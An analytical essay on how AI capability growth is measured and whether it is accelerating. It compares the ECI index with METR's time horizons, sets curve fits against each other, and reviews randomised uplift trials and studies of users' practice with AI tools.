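The step from o3 to GPT-5 makes up 13 percent of the whole ECI gain in the table but 35 percent of the gain in minutes. Counted in doublings, it is 13 percent again. Ho and colleagues put the relationship into a formula, with the time horizon in minutes and *C* as capability on their original scale:

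time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Each gain of about 0.19 in *C* doubles the time horizon, so the straight line on one chart and the steep exponential on the other show the same finding in different units. A reader makes this point in the comments on Lewis's essay.

People disagree about which of the two charts shows capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the time horizon. It sets GPT-4's 80% time horizon to 1, expresses other models' horizons as multiples of it, and projects the resulting trend in "AI capabilities" to the end of 2030.

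Lewis thinks that counting each added minute of time horizon as an equal gain in capability leads to absurd results. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so by this measure one routine upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At any point on an exponential curve that doubles every six months, the last seven months add more minutes than all earlier history.

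His explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with task difficulty. Psychologists who study test-taking find that completion times are distributed in roughly this way, and METR found that its own engineers did some tasks about ten times faster than outside professionals. If he is right, steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in time horizon, and the steepness of the curve reflects how humans work at least as much as how AI improves. The time horizon doubles with about every additional 6 percent of METR's tasks that models complete.

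### How the logistic curve sets the ECI's intervals

Using the ECI instead doesn't settle the matter, because its intervals depend on the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. With that curve, a rise from 50 to 73 percent on any benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. If they had assumed a straight line, the first rise would count about one and a half times as much as the second.

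We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it explained 86.8 percent of the variation, compared with 86.4 percent for the logistic curve. He considers this a minor problem because any reasonable curve gives much the same overall picture.

He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, which is only shifted or stretched for each benchmark. Scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks may each rise differently as ability increases. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores establish only the order of the models. A straight ECI trend could then be redrawn as an accelerating or slowing one that fits the scores just as well.

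### How the tests could produce a shared bend

Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Around the middle of 2024, when the ECI trend became steeper, many new benchmarks appeared that tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Developers were starting to release models trained for that kind of work. Lewis suggests that the index came to favour the new models' strengths and exaggerated their progress. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

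A steady rise in ability could also look like acceleration on METR's tasks, even though every model gets the same ones, because METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks. The easiest quarter or so are single software actions that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the others are longer jobs with many steps. A small improvement on each step makes more difference in longer jobs. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on a 20-step job rises from 12 to 36 percent. Progress on METR's tasks seems to speed up at about the point where models have mastered the short ones.

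One odd result supports this account. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data would lower its time horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length.

None of this proves that the 2024 acceleration came from the tests. Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive, because steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a real speed-up that the ECI measured correctly. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most models tested on them score near the top. But if the same flaw can affect both series, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

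### What a unit in hours adds

The best reply to Lewis is that time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero and mean the same to everyone. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob agrees that designers can stretch or compress a benchmark's scale by packing it with tasks of similar difficulty. She is less worried about measures that estimate a real-world quantity, such as time horizons and uplift. A forecast that models will complete half of all 16-hour tasks in a given set by a certain date can turn out right or wrong, regardless of what capability really is.

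A sudden change of slope in a fixed series is also informative. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner, so an abrupt change in the pace of progress in 2024 would show up on any smoothly related scale. However, a false corner could appear where a series switches from one kind of task to another, and with only a few models it is hard to tell a corner from a gradual bend. Single benchmarks offer a partial check because their contents stay the same. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark.

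Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to test how far hours can be trusted as a unit of AI capability. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results and compared that with the time people needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. From GPT-4 to o1-preview, the best models' time horizons moved through much of this easier range.

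Nguyen and Fithian also scored the models' ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published trend almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's curve is therefore a good measure of ability on its tasks, even though equal multiples of time don't always mean equal gains in ability. The check doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation of the 2024 bend, because the statistical model gives every task the same slope.

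A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The reply to Lewis therefore justifies forecasts in hours for a stated set of tasks, but not the claim that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable.

### Fitting rival curves

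Even with the unit settled, a small difference in growth rate compounds into a large difference in time horizon. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, while one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold. Over three years, the first grows about 35-fold and the second 512-fold. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, the slower trend would reach a working month of 160 hours around April 2028, and the faster one around May 2027.

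Researchers fit an exponential by taking the logarithm of each time horizon and finding the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. To model growth faster than exponential, they can add a term in time squared, which bends the line upwards, or fit a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To fit an S-shaped curve, they must also estimate its ceiling.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows why an S-curve is hard to recognise early on. If *A* grows exponentially at rate *k*, it adds *kA* per unit of time. Logistic growth adds *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is at 5 percent of the ceiling, logistic growth is only 5 percent slower than exponential growth. Similarly, a hyperbola may describe a process well for a while before some limit takes hold.

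The invented series below all start at 1 and grow at nearly the same rate at first. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Period | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 105 |
| 8 | 72 | 256 | 622 |

METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Measurements with that much uncertainty could not tell the three curves apart at period 4, but could easily do so by period 8.

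Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in the real data. He fitted four trends in ability to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The straight line, which corresponds to an exponential time horizon, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The 125-year threshold in the table comes from a forecast of fully automated coding.

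| Trend in ability | 50% time horizon reaches one month | 50% time horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
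| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but he could not estimate that date from the data. A METR researcher replied that the results going back to 2019 probably favour a straight line or a power law that curves slightly upwards. Moss then refitted the trends to all the data and still found little difference in fit.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the case for a slowdown. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and concluded that growth had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted it to minimize errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimized errors in its logarithm. Errors in the time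 horizon itself depend mostly on the few newest models, so this comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve within months. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. METR's results just before and after June 2025 were 91 and 137 minutes, so a turning point then implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the data, was already above that. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval was above it.

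Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an S-curve for basic ability, with a turning point in November 2024, by one for reasoning, with a turning point in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levels off. By then, METR's tasks had become too easy to test the prediction, but the record ECI scores of November 2026 were above the earlier trend, which is evidence against a plateau so far. The general idea could still be right, since a series of S-curves can look like one exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

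Forecasts of runaway growth also have a poor record. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how three researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the predicted growth.

Li and colleagues also estimated how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from a constant pace. At a 5 percent error rate, the observer needs about 24 improvements if each one raises the rate at which the next ones arrive by 5 percent, and about 15 if each raises it by 10 percent. These figures assume the best case, in which the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and the size of the possible increase. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break used 17 record-setting models and had neither of those advantages.

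### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

Any series of noisy measurements has stretches that look steeper than the rest. An analyst who tests every date for a break and keeps the strongest result is therefore more likely to get a false alarm than one who tests a single date chosen in advance. If each test had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but it can still be large.

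Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the break in the ECI trend, but counted the chosen date as only one extra parameter in its AIC and BIC comparisons. That penalty is probably too small for such a wide search. The interval for the size of the speed-up is more trustworthy, because Epoch AI repeated the date search in each random resample.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems judge research experiments compared with human experts. Its main measure doubled every 14.0 months before a break in December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. The interval for the later doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the break date held fixed, and a wider 1.7 to 5.0 months when the researchers chose the date again in each resample.

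New data offer a stronger test because the date was chosen without them. At its pace from before April 2024, the ECI record would have reached about 162 by November 2026, 12 points below the actual figure. Even allowing for Epoch AI's refitting of the index, a return to the old pace is very unlikely.

### Counting only record-setting models

Most capability trends include only models that set a record when they came out. This makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it favors models whose scores were too high by chance. Such a score then stands as the record until a later model beats it.

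The bias grows with the number of models. If equally good models are each scored with a typical error of 2 points, the highest of five scores will be about 2.3 points above the true level on average, and the highest of twenty about 3.7. If companies went from releasing five such models a year to twenty, the record would rise by 1.4 points without any progress. That is too little to explain a speed-up of 7 points a year in the ECI, but it could matter when a claim of acceleration is based on two or three models.

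The choice of the last model also matters. Ge and colleagues' S-curve would have been much harder to defend if their data had ended with Opus 4.5. Small sets of test tasks add to the problem. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's earlier task set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. The topics were public, so developers could have trained on similar work, even by accident. A reply to the article says that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data also support the exponential trend.

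### Output per hour as a measure

Economic measures avoid part of this problem, and Lewis considers them the least bad option. If an insurance office handles 5 percent more claims per hour one year and 10 percent more the next, we can say without a theory of intelligence that its output per hour has accelerated. The comparison is more complicated when the claims become easier or the office starts doing other work, because someone then has to decide how much each kind of work counts.

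Even with a good unit of measurement, a forecast can be unreasonable. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay says that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Output per hour is also much harder than a test score to attribute to AI models, because the insurance office's figures reflect adoption, practice and changes in the mix of tasks as well as any improvement in the model.

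## Trials that compare work with and without AI, and with older and newer models

A randomised trial removes some of the influences mixed into ordinary output figures. Chance decides who works with AI, or on which tasks, so the spread of AI through an office can't affect the result. But one trial measures the uplift from AI at only one date. To show that the uplift is growing, researchers have to repeat the trial, which METR found hard to do with software developers because many no longer wanted to work without AI. Trials that compare older and newer models avoid this problem, but the main ones so far have used short tasks.

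### What random assignment isolates

Suppose a developer lists 40 tasks and flips a coin for each one to decide whether she may use AI on it. The two groups of tasks will be about equally hard on average, and the same person does both. If the tasks with AI take 30 percent less time, the difference comes from AI or from chance, and chance matters less the more tasks she does. When the work is fixed in advance, uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it, here 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

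That figure applies to one date, one group of people and one set of tasks. To measure growth, researchers need a second trial with the same kind of people, tasks, pay and timekeeping. To measure acceleration, they need at least three trials, because two give only one growth rate. Each trial also adds error, so if all three were as precise as METR's first one, growth of 20 percent between the first two would have to be followed by growth of about 75 percent before researchers could distinguish the acceleration from chance.

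The well-known studies of 2023 to 2025 can't be used like a repeated trial to track gains over time, because the people, work and measures differed along with the models. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* lists gains of 14 to 15 percent in issues resolved per hour by customer service agents, 56 percent in speed on a set coding task, and 26 percent in tasks completed by developers in three field experiments.

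Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 results from 14 studies of programmers published between 2022 and 2025. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary), with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58. As they added the studies in order of publication, the running average settled near 0.33, even though models improved a great deal in those years. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

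The data are too mixed to conclude much about models. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If later studies took place more often in real projects, the smaller effects there could hide a rise in uplift. A running average also reacts slowly. If the first eight results averaged 0.2 and the next eight 0.5, it would end at only 0.35.

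### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were old, averaged more than a million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

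Each developer listed tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether AI was allowed. Defining the tasks first prevents a common problem with counts of finished work, which can rise simply because people who use AI split their work into smaller pieces. When the draw allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

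The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks that allowed AI took 19 percent longer, with an interval of 2 to 39 percent. This estimate corrects for the fact that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. Without the correction, the difference was 34 percent.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. A 20 percent saving implies an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84. This gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains, including those in METR's 2026 survey.

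Screen recordings help explain the lost time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Many knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge that the work required.

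Lack of practice may also explain the slowdown, since only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but with only 16 developers they couldn't test this precisely. They also warn against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

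### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect was changing. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. METR (2026) reported a speed-up for both returning and new developers, but both confidence intervals include zero.

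| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Uplift | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

METR called the result unreliable, mainly because of selection effects, meaning that the developers and tasks in the study differed from those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

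METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Agents made it harder to record time, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no simple way to say how long either took. Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

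A made-up example shows how withholding tasks from a trial can lower the estimated uplift. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so all ten would take her 69 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.45. If she withholds the three quick ones, the researchers see only tasks that take nine hours instead of ten, and estimate an uplift of 1.11.

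A year later, better models reduce five of the ten tasks to two hours each. Her true uplift rises to 1.82, but if she withholds those five tasks, the trial still measures 1.11. As AI improves, more work drops out of the trial, so measured uplift can stay flat while true uplift rises, in this example by a quarter. For this reason, METR thinks its estimate is probably too low and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

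In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to use METR's published data to estimate the bias. Across the whole sample, AI saved 6 percent of the time. For tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, it saved 12 percent, and the developer who gained most saved about 25 percent. TFD estimated a saving of 20 percent by assuming that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing and that they resembled the high end of the sample.

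That is a rough guess, and TFD deliberately chose assumptions that lead to a large saving. It also relies on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand. If the tasks they were unwilling to do by hand include many like the one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the true figure could be well above 20 percent.

### Why the 45 percent rise cannot be divided

The two METR trials come closest to directly measuring how much AI's effect on working speed has grown. Tasks with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for returning developers in the second. Dividing 1.19 by 0.82 gives 1.45, so the speed of AI-assisted work relative to unassisted work rose by 45 percent between the trials. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the interval for that increase runs from roughly 5 to 100 percent.

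Better models, more practice, or a move from an editor with AI suggestions to agents could each explain the whole rise. So could a combination, such as a 20 percent gain from models and gains of 10 percent each from practice and better choice of tasks, which multiply to 1.45. We can't tell from the trials which explanation is right, because models, tools and experience all changed between trials.

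The starting point is also uncertain, because the figure of 1.19 comes from all 16 original developers and only ten returned. If AI had slowed those ten less than the other six, their true improvement was smaller than 45 percent. The withheld tasks, however, bias the estimate downward. For the new recruits, the same calculation gives a rise of 24 percent, but they were different people working on different projects.

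Even a perfectly measured 45 percent rise would not show acceleration, because there is no earlier growth rate to compare it with. METR planned changes for future trials, including shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each developer to work either with AI throughout or without it. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, included no new trial of this kind.

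METR has also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to review 5,305 records of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these estimates as an upper bound on the gain in productivity. People often give an agent tasks they would never have spent hours on themselves, so the time saved on those tasks overstates their value.

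### Trials that change only the model

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials in fields from biosecurity to education. Many of the difficulties the researchers described were the same as METR's. Companies update a model while a trial is running, people's skill with AI changes, and the ordinary way of working without AI disappears. Their proposed remedies include keeping fixed versions of models and sharing standard sets of tasks.

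A trial that randomly assigns people to older and newer models can use both remedies. The trial takes place at one date, so experience is about the same in every group. Any difference between the groups then comes from the models or from chance. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments of this kind.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professionals who translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each participant first did a task without AI to measure their skill, then did five short tasks either with one of 13 models or without any. Before each of the five tasks, participants practised with the model they would use. Three experienced translators graded the work, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

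The average task took 414 seconds with a model's help and 601 without it. Merali then compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase cut the time by 12.3 percent, raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1 percent, and improved grades. Most of the benefit went to slower translators, whose time fell by 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for faster ones. So as models improve, average uplift would grow faster in an office with more slow workers, even if other offices used the same models.

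The second experiment, reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more kinds of work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract, which took about 26 minutes on average. Participants again used one of 13 models or none. The models ranged from Llama-2, a 2023 model, to GPT-5, according to Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*.

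Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, which makes people about 9 percent faster. At that rate, the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have cut the time per task by about 18 percent, while METR's time horizon grew about 25-fold. These figures are compatible because a person still has to read the task, judge the answer and hand in the work, and a longer time horizon helps little on a 26-minute task that an earlier model could already handle.

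Quality improved even less. When models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People working with the models scored about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong, which means they improved on weak models' work but made strong models' work worse. Merali concludes that users limit what they get from better models. A reader of his summary points out that the lack of improvement depends heavily on two unusual results, and the translators' grades did rise with better models.

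### How far Merali's rates can be trusted

The yearly figure of 8 percent may overstate the gain from newer models. Merali assigned each model the number of months between November 2022 and its release, and assigned zero to people without AI. If the calculation includes those people, part of the 8 percent comes from having any AI at all.

The effect of compute in the second experiment is weaker still. A tenfold increase cut the time by about 6 percent, but a result that large would arise by chance about 31 percent of the time if compute had no effect. Merali still attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better training methods and other advances. Another reader objects that compute and training methods improved together, so a calculation that looks only at compute credits it with some of the gain from the other advances.

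The participants used a plain chat window and could not run agents. The yearly saving was 10.7 percent for analytical tasks but only 4.8 percent, and possibly zero, for tasks that required several steps with other software. Agents that can use the software directly might have produced a very different result. Merali's tasks also took less than an hour, whereas much professional work takes days.

When Merali registered the trial in May 2025, he expected to test 16 models across five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The paper covers 13 models and three professions, though with about twice as many participants as planned.

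The main limit of Merali's study as evidence on acceleration is that he fitted a straight line to the logarithm of task time, which assumes a constant percentage gain. To find acceleration, he would have to show larger yearly gains between recent models than between earlier ones. The data are probably too noisy for that, since even the straight-line trend is barely distinguishable from chance. His forecast that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent in a decade also assumes that the 8 percent saving repeats every year.

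### A model withdrawn for 19 days

A larger test took place in real work in 2026, when a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The users did not choose when to switch, and they probably gained or lost little skill in 19 days.

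In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. She used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups over the same days so that events affecting both cancel out. Her main measure was the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the shared code) within a week.

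Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also compared the weeks just before and after five ordinary model upgrades in 2026. The share of merged pull requests changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests per week than those who did not (−4.9 to +10.2).

The main measure, the share of pull requests merged within a week, had little room to improve. It was already 93 percent among future Fable 5 users before the release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the code had also merged it in 95 percent of cases, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. The number of merges per week isn't capped at 100 percent, but it counts a small correction the same as a major feature and doesn't measure how long either took. A developer who finishes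 the same work in half the time may stop earlier, leaving the weekly count unchanged.

Hua thinks developers mostly gave AI work that the older model could already do. Pull request descriptions didn't get longer after the upgrades, and the share that added new features stayed the same. If Hua is right, a one-week comparison misses the gain that comes later, when people learn to hand over harder work. But that later gain would come from both the better model and practice.

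The results are still compatible with steady progress at Merali's rate. At 9 percent a year, two months of model progress would make people about 1.4 percent faster. Hua's interval for weekly merges includes both that figure and zero, but it makes it unlikely that a typical upgrade immediately raised merged pull requests by much more than 10 percent.

### Repeating the same tasks with each new model

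Repeating a trial regularly would produce a series of results instead of these isolated ones. Merali is building ECONbench, a permanent panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts to do standard tasks whenever a major model comes out. There is also an informal proposal for a smaller version with software engineers and a pool of about 50 tasks.

In this version, some engineers do the tasks with the current model and others do them with the next one. No engineer does the same task twice, because the second attempt would be faster with any model. Fifty tasks of about an hour each, at $200 an hour, would cost $10,000 per model. Nobody has to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for avoiding METR's trial.

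The gains measured in successive comparisons can also be multiplied together. If each of three new models makes the same work 10 percent faster than the one before, the total gain is 33 percent. If the gain per year rises from one release to the next, uplift on those tasks is accelerating. Researchers have to retest the older model alongside the newer one, with engineers assigned at random. Otherwise the later group's extra experience with AI would be counted as an improvement in the model.

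A trial with fifty tasks would detect only large changes. If different engineers' times for the same task typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the margin of error with one engineer per model on each task would be about 20 percent. Using three engineers per model would reduce it to about 11 percent but triple the cost. Half a year of progress at Merali's rate is about 4 percent, and reducing the margin to that level would take around 1,100 tasks with one engineer per model.

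Choosing the tasks is also difficult. They need clear answers so that graders can score them quickly, but if AI companies train on similar work, the trial could be biased in the same way as benchmarks. The set of tasks would also go out of date as models learn to do some of them alone and engineers move on to other work. METR's older tasks have the advantage that people have already been timed on them without AI, but the newest models can do most of them without help, so researchers would learn little from them about what a person and a model can do together.

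## Following the same workers over time: practice or better models?

In Merali's experiments and after the sudden loss of Fable 5, researchers could separate the effect of the model from that of the user's experience because the model changed while users' experience barely did. Company records cover much longer stretches of real work, and researchers can use them to compare each worker's output before and after AI. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as talent or seniority. But over months and years, workers gain practice while their models get better, and researchers can't separate the two effects using output records alone.

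### Calendar month, adoption month and months of use

Let *t* be the calendar month, *c* the month in which a worker adopted AI, and *m* the number of months of use since then. For every worker,

*t* = *c* + *m*

Someone who adopted AI in month 3 and has used it for five months is now in month 8. Suppose that each of the three has a steady effect on output:

log(output) = constant + *p* × *t* + *q* × *c* + *r* × *m*

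The calendar slope *p* includes the effect of better models and of anything else that changes from month to month. The slope *q* measures how later adopters differ from earlier ones, and *r* is the learning effect of each month of use.

Adding any number *k* to *p* and subtracting it from *q* and *r* changes the prediction by *k* × (*t* − *c* − *m*), which is always zero, so the new slopes fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. The table shows three sets of slopes that predict the same output for the worker in month 8. The figures are in log points, where a rise of *b* log points multiplies output by e^*b*.

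| Story | Calendar slope *p* | Adoption slope *q* | Practice slope *r* | Predicted gain in month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models improve, nobody learns | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Some of each | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Models stand still, users learn | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

A gain of 0.32 log points means output is 1.38 times as high. The three explanations also make the same prediction for every other worker and month, so a larger sample would not help tell them apart.

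Researchers can compare workers in three ways, and each comparison reveals only a combination of two slopes.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in successive months | Adoption month | *p* + *r* |
| Successive groups of newcomers | Months of use | *p* + *q* |
| Old and new users in the same month | Calendar month | *r* − *q* |

The third result is the first minus the second, so it adds no information. If later adopters were no different from earlier ones, *q* would be zero and the results would determine the other two slopes, but early adopters usually do differ.

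The identity hides a steady pace of model progress in output data, but an acceleration can still show up. If progress accelerates, the equation also needs a term such as *s* × *t*², which equals *s* × (*c*² + 2*cm* + *m*²). The 2*cm* part multiplies adoption month by months of use, and separate effects of the two can't reproduce it. Later adopters would therefore gain more in their first six months than earlier adopters gained in theirs. But the same pattern would appear if practice were worth more with newer models, or if the company reorganised its work faster and faster.

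### Evidence that practice matters

An experiment with image models gives the most direct comparison between a model upgrade and users' adjustment to it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 1,893 people who tried to recreate a target image by writing prompts. Participants were randomly assigned to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model silently rewrote their prompts. They didn't know which one they had. They made at least ten attempts within 25 minutes, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

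People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, they got 51 percent of the improvement. The other 49 percent came from the different prompts people wrote once they saw how DALL-E 3 responded. Automatically rewriting prompts removed 58 percent of the improvement, so it did not replace this adjustment.

The even split depends on which change is counted first. If the old prompts score 60 on the old model and 70 on the new one, and the new prompts score 80 on the new model, then upgrading first and changing the prompts second gives 10 points to each. But if the new prompts would also have scored 60 on the old model, changing them first adds nothing, and the upgrade then adds all 20 points. In that case, part of the gain can't be credited to either change alone, as when adoption and uplift rise together.

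A 25-minute session with image models is weak evidence of how large the learning effect is in an office, but it does show that some skill is specific to one model. A worker with a year of practice may have to relearn part of that skill after an upgrade, so the effects of practice and model quality don't simply add up, although the equation above treats them as if they do.

Data from real use cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of practice. The higher success rate that Anthropic found among longer-standing users comes from a single week of conversations, so the gap measures *r* − *q*, which is practice minus any advantage of later adopters. Later adopters seem to be more casual users, which would widen the gap without any learning. The newest users devoted 44 percent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38 percent for people who had signed up a year earlier.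 Longer-standing users also worked back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less often, but they may have learnt to work this way or done so from the start.

Knowledge of the subject also helps, and a worker can have it before ever using an AI tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had succeeded and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached that standard 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at an intermediate level or above. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a clearly worded session might score well on both.

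Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and the estimated market value of the average session rose by 27 percent. Success rates rose both for people in software jobs and for others. Better models would produce all of these changes, but so would more experienced users or a change in who was using the tool.

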